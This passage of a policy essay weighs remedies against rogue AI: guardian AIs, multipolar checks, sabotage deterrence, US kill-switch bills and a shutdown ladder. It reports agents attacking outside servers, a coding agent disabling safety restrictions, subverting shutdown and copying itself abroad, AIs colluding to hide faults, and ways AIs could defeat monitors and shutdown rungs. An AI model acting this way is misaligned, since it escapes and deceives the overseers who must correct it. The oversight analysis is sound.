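A week before the institute published its result, the NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* of "a marked rise" since September in real attacks that used AI agents. But it also judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The agents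 were just faster, cheaper and more thorough, and could find within minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that stealthier tools might follow.

The two findings seem to conflict, since the institute's network followed many of those good practices and was still compromised every time. The main reason is probably that the institute tested some of the strongest models in the world with their safeguards off, while the attackers in the NCSC's account mostly combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Many victims had also neglected basic precautions, so their attackers didn't need anything better. The NCSC could judge only the attacks it knew about, and it is less likely to know about quiet, skilful ones.

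Both findings can therefore be true, but the reassuring one may not remain so. The NCSC responded to the institute's result the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warned that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Good practice works against today's typical attacker, but as open models catch up with Astra, typical attackers will be able to do what only Astra can do now. A cap would help to keep the NCSC's November advice sufficient only if it took effect before then.

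The NCSC's judgement is more relevant to a rogue group under a cap, because such a group would be more like the attackers the NCSC described than like Astra. This summer's accidents also fit that judgement. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. A company can cancel an exposed password without a more powerful AI, but it has to know that the password is exposed.

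### Why defenders are slower

The defenders in the model lost when they were slow or divided, and there is evidence that real defenders are both. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. According to Martin, Chismon expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defensive systems are not mature enough to rely on.

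An attacker can tolerate an unreliable agent more easily than a defender can. If an attacker's agent crashes a hospital's server while trying to break in, the attacker loses very little and tries again, whereas a defensive agent that crashes the server causes the harm it was meant to prevent. The defender therefore tests the agent first and has a person check what it does, and both take time. This is a smaller version of the hunter/killer dilemma, and it exists with or without a cap.

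Defenders have one advantage that attackers lack, which is that when a software maker fixes a flaw, the fix protects every customer who installs it. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a November speech that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (reported in Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026)). But customers who don't install a fix are still exposed, and attackers can study the fix to learn where the flaw was.

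The British government wants to use large numbers of defensive agents. Futurescot reported in July that the NCSC envisages "red" agents that search for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain attacks at machine speed. This matches the defence in the model, where many systems work together and none is stronger than the attacker's. In *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, Pete Luban, a security officer at AttackIQ, said the biggest challenge would be getting government, infrastructure operators and private companies to share intelligence that others could trust and act on.

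### Limits that no AI can exceed

Some defences work even if the attacker is more powerful than the defender. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and his RAND colleague Chad Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. For example, if someone encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message and never reuses the key, no amount of intelligence can recover the message from the encrypted text alone. Similarly, no hacker can open a valve over a network if the valve can only be turned by hand.

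*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends a related approach for cases where people cannot regain control, which is to invest immediately in resilience and so reduce the number of things a rogue AI could attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* goes further and considers defences that could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm. Such defences would be hard to build, but they would also stop criminals, hostile states and a company trying to seize power, and even open models would no longer threaten human survival. That would remove much of the reason for a cap and much of the objection to one.

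Hardening mostly keeps intruders out, though, and does much less about systems already inside. The freight and trading systems in the grain scenario have valid passwords and permission to place orders, so better encryption would not slow them down. Requiring a person to approve large orders would slow them down, as long as the coding agent could not remove that requirement.

The same techniques can also protect a rogue agent. Vermeer notes that his AI tools would be useless if the rogue AI had fixed the flaws that let them into the machines it controlled. If no one could find the owner, or the owner refused to help, the rescuer would be attacking a hardened computer. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at that task every time, while both versions of Astra succeeded. This task is the strongest reason to want a more powerful AI in reserve.

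## Should one body be allowed a stronger AI to police the rest?

Under a cap, keeping a more powerful AI in reserve means exempting someone from the limit. The exempt system would be a guardian AI, built to be stronger than the systems others may run and used to stop them if they go rogue. People proposed guardian AIs years before anyone drafted a treaty to cap AI. The proposals differ on who would give the guardian its orders, and in two of them it would take orders from no one.

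### A world police force

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to want one. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Bostrom considers steering research away from such technologies, changing people's motives and restricting dangerous materials, and finds that each helps only in some cases. He thinks civilisation could survive most of these technologies if states could reliably stop any person or small group from doing something catastrophic, and if a world authority could reliably stop states from doing so.

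To illustrate the policing, he imagines that everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can send a drone or the police. At about $140 per person a year, tagging everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

To illustrate the need for a world authority, he imagines that technology has made it safe for a state to strike first with nuclear weapons. The authority could scrap every warhead and send inspectors, or it could keep some warheads itself "as a buffer against any breakout attempt". Letting it keep a guardian AI would be the same kind of exemption. But unlike a warhead, the AI might act without anyone telling it to.

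Bostrom doesn't say whether all this would be good overall. A despot could use the surveillance to prevent rebellion, and a world government, like any singleton, would have no neighbours to correct it. He also doubts that states can wait for an emergency before building the system, because they might have only hours or days of warning and it would take years to build. They could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, though he admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent parties before it could operate. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and points to the dangers of relying too much on governance.

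### A nanny and a gatekeeper

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel would give the job of policing to an AI. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes one perhaps as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and would control robots, self-driving cars and the systems that run buildings. Its programmers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, quickly making itself smarter, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would help to abolish disease and scarcity, and would suppress any technology that threatened its work. Within 200 years (a number he picked for convenience), it would have to hand over the world to a more intelligent AI. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also considers a version that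 never hands over control.

Goertzel's argument challenges caps. He thinks that nobody can halt technology, that doing great damage with it keeps getting easier, and that people are becoming less able to monitor it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested giving up only the most dangerous technologies, but Goertzel doubts that anyone could enforce even that without a nanny AI. On this view, the nanny AI is a necessary part of a ban rather than an exception to it.

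Either one party would install the nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more than they do now. After that, nobody would control it. People could argue that it had misunderstood its goals, and it would be programmed to keep an open mind about that, but Goertzel concedes that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a guardian with a much smaller job, a "gatekeeper" superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. It would begin by spreading the idea that people should run their own affairs. If researchers still tried to build a superintelligence, it would discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories. Its designers would make the goal survive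 every improvement the gatekeeper made to itself, so they could not change the goal later either.

The gatekeeper is one of twelve futures in Tegmark's book, and he does not recommend it. Conn (2017) summarises it in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* as a future in which technological progress would stall for good. Another of the twelve, called "1984", is a version run by people, in which a surveillance state bans certain AI research. Tegmark credits the gatekeeper idea to Anthony Aguirre, whose plan for a cap, published eight years later, makes no exception for a stronger AI to police the rest.

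In the grain scenario, a gatekeeper would let the mills close because nobody there is building a superintelligence. A nanny would step in because its mandate includes helping to end scarcity. This is a problem for anyone who wants a guardian with a narrow, safe-sounding purpose, since such a guardian would ignore the group of weaker systems that caps might leave unstoppable.

### Bengio's laboratories and his Scientist AI

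In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, proposes an international network of nonprofit laboratories that governments would oversee jointly. The laboratories would work in the public interest and study how to defend against rogue AIs, including with AI systems of their own. He wants several laboratories so that if one loses control of its AI, or its government tries to misuse that AI, the others can respond. They would have to keep some of their methods secret so that a rogue AI couldn't prepare for them.

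His other proposal is for an AI that does not act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. The other answers questions by weighing those theories, and states how uncertain it is. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and a simple rule blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. The agent's operator would install this check, and either the operator or a regulator could set the threshold.

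The Scientist AI avoids the main danger of the nanny, because a system with no goals has no reason to take over. But it screens an agent's actions only if the agent's operators have installed it. A coding agent that restarted itself on rented servers abroad would no longer be checked. The Scientist AI could also allow every step that leads to an accident. Removing one approval step from ordering software looks fairly harmless unless the Scientist AI also has information about what the freight and trading systems are doing.

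| Guardian | Who would control it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| World authority with a reserve arsenal | An international body, or one dominant state | Inspect, police and threaten force against anyone who breaks out |
| AI Nanny | Nobody after it is installed | Watch the world, run much of its machinery and suppress dangerous technology |
| Gatekeeper | Nobody | Watch for attempts to build a rival superintelligence and sabotage them |
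| Network of public laboratories | Several governments, under joint oversight | Develop defences against rogue AIs |
| Scientist AI | The operator of each agent, perhaps under a regulator | Estimate the risk of an action so that a rule can block it |

### What if the guardian goes rogue?

An AI strong enough to stop every other system may also be too strong for anyone to stop. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making such a "nanny" safe would require solving most of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that keeps humane goals however intelligent it becomes (*Nanny AI*, an encyclopaedia entry, summarises their argument). Goertzel thinks a nanny would be much easier, because he sees the hard part of Friendly AI as preserving its goals while it rewrites itself, and a nanny would be strongly inhibited from rewriting itself.

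In a discussion of *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* on the forum LessWrong, a reader replied to him that even if the AI never changed, the world would, and so would the definitions the AI uses to make sense of it. Its goals could therefore come to mean something its programmers never intended. The reader also pointed out that much could go wrong with a rule against doing anything most people would oppose if they knew about it, because the AI would have to predict the opinion of billions of people about something it had not told them.

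Goertzel also replies to those who expect any powerful AI to seek more power. He says that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that the best-known argument for power-seeking in AI applies to systems that compete with equals, which a nanny would not have. The July attack makes this less comforting, since those agents had no rivals to beat and many still sought access to other people's computers.

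*Narrow AI Nanny* proposes a simpler guardian, a worldwide surveillance system that runs on narrow AI. It would be less likely to make its own plans, but people would then have to make them, and those people would control a surveillance state.

Bengio's network deals with the problem by having more than one guardian. Suppose there are five laboratories with equally strong guardians, that each has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its own, and that any three can stop the other two. At least one guardian goes rogue with probability

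1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23,

so there is more trouble than there would be with a single guardian. But the sound laboratories are outnumbered only if three or more guardians fail, which has a probability of

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about one in 860, compared with one in 20 for a lone guardian. The figures are invented, and they assume that failures are independent. If all five laboratories use the same model, they might all fail together, and the chance is back to one in 20. The laboratories would need different models from different developers, which makes the network more expensive and harder to manage.

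### Who could seize it?

A guardian AI that obeys its owner perfectly can still be disastrous if the owner misuses it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone trying to seize power has always needed many other people, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, and these people can refuse. AI systems that can do their jobs remove that obstacle. The paper warns about AI workforces loyal to a single leader, loyalties that developers hide inside models, and a few people having exclusive access to abilities such as hacking or planning military strategy.

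A guardian would closely fit the last of these descriptions. It would be the best hacker in the world, a small group would control it, and the law would authorise it to break into other people's computers. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that argues for spreading power among many systems, adds that a body this powerful attracts people who will do anything to get to the top. The guardian would also be an obvious target for theft.

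The usual reply is to divide control. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits for hidden loyalties, rules against helping with coups, and wider access to powerful systems so that no small group has them to itself. Bostrom's idea of requiring consent from several parties would help too. If five governments each held a key and any four could activate the guardian, a president who wanted to use it against the opposition would need three other governments to agree. But requiring consent would also slow legitimate uses. The grain loop repeats in minutes, and contacting four governments might take longer than that.

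It also matters what the guardian may do without asking permission. Most of the nanny's power to oppress comes from its surveillance and its control of everyday machinery, but a guardian can break into one hardened computer without either. A model that is kept on isolated machines, used against one named target at a time and then returned to storage would be much less useful to a dictator. It would also be less useful against rogue copies that multiply by the hour, as with the hunters that Vermeer considered.

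### Building what the ban forbids

Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks a ban on superintelligence would create a monopoly on it. He was responding to an October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The statement called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it. In a debate with Tegmark that November, Ball argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe (see Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Under a ban, "only the specially sanctioned group is allowed to conduct this research". That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a cartel of governments, which he also considers dangerous.

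His earlier written response was harsher. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes him as calling this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", because the governments in charge would already have armies and police. He also worries about private power, and told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there could be dangerous imbalances if AI companies became worth $50 trillion.

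Tegmark replied that the law does not have to define superintelligence or appoint anyone to build it. A company that wants to release a powerful system would have to persuade independent experts that the harms were acceptably small, as drug companies do. He gave the example of nuclear reactors, where a company must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before it may start construction.

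Engineers can estimate a reactor's meltdown risk from its physics before it is built, but nobody can estimate an AI's risk that way before training it. Tegmark's standards would therefore in effect ban the strongest systems until the science improved. He would presumably be content with that, but it would leave no stronger AI to police the rest.

Ball's objection depends on the word "until". According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a 2025 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. A permanent ban would not require a sanctioned group to test anything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he had imagined the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

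The objection is also much weaker against a cap set well below superintelligence. Models far above the limit in the 2025 draft agreement already exist, and people have tested them for months. A coalition could keep one of these to police other systems instead of building anything more dangerous, though its lead would shrink unless the ban on research held.

### One decisive act, or many smaller ones

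Some people want a stronger AI only to stop others from building dangerous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, makes the case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Even if a careful developer builds a powerful AI and keeps it under control, a careless developer may build another a few months later and lose control of it. To prevent this, the careful developer has to use its AI to stop everyone else, which Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. His stand-in example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He does not propose that particular act, but he expects any effective one to be about as far outside what politicians will discuss. He also doubts that an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment could carry one out.

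The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks even planning such an act is harmful. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argues that a laboratory planning to shut down all its competitors by force gives every other laboratory and government a reason to fear it. Those laboratories and governments will trust it less and race harder, and some may act against it first. Its own staff also have to wonder who will give the orders.

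Critch's alternative is to reach the same outcome through many actions by different people and institutions. He admits in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that this takes more coordination, but it may be more practical and require fewer extreme risks. According to a commenter's paraphrase of the exchange below that post, Yudkowsky objected that even Critch's own example, an "AI immune system", would need steps that are politically unthinkable today.

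Yudkowsky is right that a slow process is no use if the careless developer is only a few months behind. But his argument assumes that nothing else restrains that developer. A cap with inspectors is an attempt at the process Critch wants, in which many governments do openly and by agreement what the GPU-destroying AI would do by force. If such a cap works, the case for a decisive act is much weaker.

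Permitted systems will go wrong repeatedly and in different ways, so stopping them under a cap would also need a guardian that keeps working, rather than a single strike. Rivals may find such a guardian less frightening in one respect, because its owner does not plan to disarm them, but more frightening in another, because it never goes away.

### Let rivals check one another

The multipolar remedy relies on many AIs of similar strength instead of a single guardian. If one goes rogue, the rest can act together to stop it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards this remedy because they think a population of AIs will probably include some friendly ones. That works only if each AI's chance of being friendly is independent of the others'. If they share training methods, a single flaw in those methods could make them all hostile.

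*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists serious dangers of having many AI powers, such as the spread of biological and digital weapons, constant takeover attempts, and traps in which everyone acts in their own interest and everyone loses. It does not claim to prove that many powers are safer than one, but it argues that people overlook the dangers of a single power. A deceptive AI has a better chance of fooling one central organisation, because more people test a model when many groups have access to it. And if a single project seems likely to take over the world, rivals with nuclear weapons may strike first.

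The post also suggests ways to make a world of many AIs more secure. One is seL4, a small operating system core that divides software into isolated parts and gives each only the permissions it needs. Its designers have proved the isolation mathematically, and vehicles that used it withstood a hacking test by the American defence research agency DARPA. Similar restrictions would help in the grain scenario, because a coding agent allowed to speed up the data but not to alter the approval step could not remove that step, however capable it was.

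Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offers a broader version in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants inventors to focus on technology that makes defence easier than attack, such as better protection against disease and more secure software. People who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful authority. Cheap, quick defences would also help the latecomer in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model.

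Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes how a world with no dominant AI could still go wrong. In his scenario, companies replace their managers with AI because it is faster and cheaper. Automated companies do best when they trade with each other, and they gradually form what he calls a production web. People can no longer tell whether the web serves them. If one company slows down, a competitor takes its place. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need to live, including farmland and drinking water.

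This story is the grain scenario on the scale of the whole economy. No AI seizes power, so the others have no one to unite against. A balance of power prevents one system from dominating the rest, but it does not prevent harm that all of them profit from. A guardian would not necessarily do better, because someone would first have to tell it that a thriving economy was the problem.

The checkers might also collude. Pricing programs keep prices high without communicating, and in July the investigators found no agent that tried to warn a human about the attack. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AIs could read one another's code to verify that a partner would keep an agreement, which would help them cooperate in cases where people can't. This would help them just as much if they agreed to keep quiet about one another's faults. AIs that check one another should probably come from different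 companies, have no private way to communicate and be rewarded for reporting faults.

### A balance of sabotage

States might check one another even if their AIs do not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the world with AI, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI. They will therefore disable the project before it is finished, and knowing this should deter any state from trying.

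A rival would escalate its sabotage gradually, starting with spying, then having insiders or hackers secretly spoil the AI's training, then openly attacking the datacentre's cooling or nearby power plants, and bombing the datacentre only as a last resort. The target could do little to prevent this. An underground datacentre would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

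Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation largely exists already but that states need to maintain it. In their view, states should make clear which actions would provoke which response, build datacentres far from cities, let rivals see enough of these sites to prevent panic, and agree not to fortify them. The precedent is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable so that neither would risk striking first. Rival states should also all keep AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states, because the threat of sabotage might not deter those groups.

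They reject both caps and guardians in their usual forms. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities it is meant to stop and nobody could verify compliance. (Inspections like those in the 2025 draft agreement are meant to make verification possible.) A national project to build superintelligence first would be visible from space and invite attack.

That objection would apply to a guardian as well. An American AI strong enough to overrule every other system would look to China like a bid for dominance, whatever Washington said it was for. A guardian that both countries controlled might survive the objection, which is another argument for sharing control. But control would have to really be shared, and China would not be reassured if it suspected that American engineers had left themselves a way in.

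MAIM is a limited way to stop rogue systems. It works by deterring an owner, and a rogue group of agents may not have one. It also depends on spotting dangerous projects early, which gets harder as better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people may never regain control once a single powerful AI gets loose, so their strategy aims mostly at prevention. Still, MAIM offers some evidence against premise 3. A state doesn't need a brilliant AI to wreck a datacentre full of them, because it can cut off the cooling, but this only stops the AIs if they are still inside.

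### The race has already started unequally

Not everyone starts with equally powerful AI, which makes a balance of power seem less natural. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. It also reported that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

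If they did, the world would have two private candidates for guardian, with none of the safeguards that Bostrom or Bengio had in mind. No treaty would say when the companies could use them, and no other government would hold a key. They would also be poor candidates because their own developers struggle to contain them. In response to the report, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

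A lead of this kind also makes the multipolar remedy less reliable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the second AI starts months after the first, while attacks and defences take only days to prepare. With the probabilities they choose, the first AI has at least a 92 per cent chance of ending up alone. Their example is about AIs that seek power, and two rival companies with strong models are better than one. But it shows that having many AIs is no protection if the others are months behind the first.

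A cap could help because it would stop the leaders from going further while the others caught up. To make them equal, a government would also have to lock up the leaders' existing models or share them, and sharing would give the models to more people who might lose control of them.

### When each remedy is better

A stronger AI is still easiest to justify against a rogue system on a hardened computer whose owner nobody can find or persuade. Even then, it is the better remedy only if the body in charge can test it thoroughly, keep it offline between emergencies and prevent any one government or company from using it alone. Rival powers also have to accept it, because otherwise they have good reason to sabotage it, and building it could start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

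Rival systems are the better choice when no one can meet those conditions, provided they are close in strength and differ in design. They are suited to countering a threat from a single system or company, because the others then have the means and a motive to resist. They also need a way to act together, because even a majority can lose to a smaller, united group if it doesn't coordinate.

Neither remedy would help much with an accident like the one between the freight and trading systems. Someone with the authority to restore the approval step has to do it, and no AI, however strong, can provide that authority.

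## Who can order a shutdown, and would the order work?

Emergency override authority is a legal power to order AI systems slowed, disconnected or shut down in a crisis. Congress has not created this power, but in June 2026 the US government used export law to get two of the world's most advanced models switched off in less than a day.

### One letter in June

On 12 June the Secretary of Commerce sent Anthropic a one-page letter about two models the company had released three days earlier. From then on, any foreign national, including Anthropic's own non-citizen engineers in California, would need an individual export licence to use them. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to turn off both models for everyone, and by midnight they were off worldwide. Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception*, a newsletter essay, stresses that the letter came without a hearing, court approval or a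 published rule.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein similarly argued in Lawfare that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The White House has other powers over AI that are just as loosely defined. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises an executive order on AI for relying on broad discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that by October the administration had what amounted to a licensing system for new models but had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

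The June letter is evidence against premise 4, because it stopped two very capable models without using any AI. But it worked because a single company controlled the running models and chose to obey, and because the models were not trying to stay on.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would put a shutdown power into law. It covers a company only if the company runs a large AI system or a product built on one, offers the system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices.

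Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider less drastic steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a service to an older version. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

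The same Secretary would give the order, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First the Secretary must determine that one of these has occurred:

- someone or something has interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system has done something its developer or operator did not intend, and this has killed at least ten people or cost at least $100 million
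- the system has hidden an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system has pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

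The four triggers do not count if they happen during structured testing. The July attack began in a test, so OpenAI's lawyers might have argued that the law did not apply. That argument would probably have failed, because Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test. A bigger problem is that nobody in government would have known whom to order to shut down, because even OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the attackers were its agents. Its report would not have been due until 4 August.

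### Would it reach the grain loop?

In the grain scenario, the fund and the freight company use their own systems and do not offer them to anyone else, so neither is covered. Their systems also probably cost less than $100 million in computing.

The coding agent is different, because the developer of the language model it runs on may well be a covered company. The bill's examples of loss of control include altering safety restrictions without permission and subverting a shutdown mechanism, and the agent did both. The Secretary could therefore order the developer to suspend the contractor's account. That would stop the agent from restarting the service again, but someone would still have to restore the approval step and take down the copy already running abroad. One covered member may give the government some control over a whole group.

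A strict cap would weaken that hold. Sixteen H100 chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a training run at the 2025 draft agreement's limit of 10^24 takes a hundred times as much:

16 chips × 168 hours × 100 = 268,800 chip-hours.

If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, that is about $800,000, less than 1 per cent of the bill's threshold. The shutdown power would still cover the largest models that companies had trained before the cap, but it would miss almost everything developers could legally train afterwards. To fix this, the Secretary would have to change the definitions when the cap came in. The bill already requires the department to update them every year and to consider what systems can do as well as what they cost.

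### The other bills

The FRONTIER Act, which appeared in the same month, would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Secretary could suspend such a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

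That definition counts the damage from the whole incident, so a model acting in a group could qualify even if other systems did most of the harm. However, the model must also be above the threshold, and the new Commerce official who would administer the law could raise that threshold but not lower it. Under a cap of 10^24, no newly trained model would be covered unless Congress changed the law.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let officials block a model only after convincing a judge that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects companies better than the other proposals do, but a rogue group could keep growing while the lawyers prepared their case. If the group doubled every day and the case took three days, the order would have to stop eight times as many copies.

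Three bills were under consideration in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested, and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues consider the third bill, the SAFE AI Act, the strongest.

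The SAFE AI Act comes close to combining a cap with an emergency power. Regulators could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and the Secretary of Commerce would receive the emergency power almost immediately, while most other parts of the law would take 18 months to start. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

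| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Status in early December 2026 | Could it reach several small systems with different owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House on 23 July | Only through a covered model they depend on, unless the Secretary widens the definitions |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, in the July version | Revised | Not in the July version |
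| Anthropic's draft | The government, after convincing a court | Leaked in October | Probably not |
| MONITOR Act | The government, through a new Commerce regulator | Introduced in the Senate | Probably not, since it licenses advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft | Probably not, since it is aimed at frontier models |

None of these is law. Lieu wanted his bill, H.R. 9917, passed by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, August 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

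States could act in the meantime. The July FRONTIER Act, aimed at laws such as California's SB-53, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. A state could pass a shutdown law with lower thresholds, and it would have direct power over data centres on its territory. A group spread over a dozen states would then face a different law in each.

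### Six ways to stop an AI

Emergency shutdown systems are routine in industry. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of refineries, where safety systems halt the process when they detect a hazard. A refinery is in one place and its engineers know where the valves are, but powerful AI runs across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

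*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a 2026 Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, lists the options in the order people would try them, starting with the precise, less disruptive ones and ending with cutting the electricity.

| Rung | What people do | Who has to do it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch for trouble | The developer or the firm using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
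| 2 | Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords and keys | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the data centre | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's landlord | One missed connection is enough to keep the AI online, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
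| 6 | Cut off grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

In July the first rung largely failed, but the second got the agents out of Hugging Face and the third stopped them at OpenAI.

The fifth rung gets harder quickly as the number of companies grows. Suppose that twenty network companies have to act, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so in time. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is

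0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The same calculation applies to a group of twenty rogue systems with twenty owners if officials need every owner to obey. The result is less discouraging if the group depends on a few members or one shared service, because officials then don't need every owner to obey.

Colgan and colleagues argue that several rungs may fail together, because a capable AI would try to make them fail. It could feed its owners false records so that nobody thinks anything is wrong, or persuade people not to order the shutdown. The rungs are therefore not independent safeguards when the AI is actively resisting. The July agents rarely tried to hide from people, so this warning applies more to future systems than to them.

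### Why cutting the power is slow

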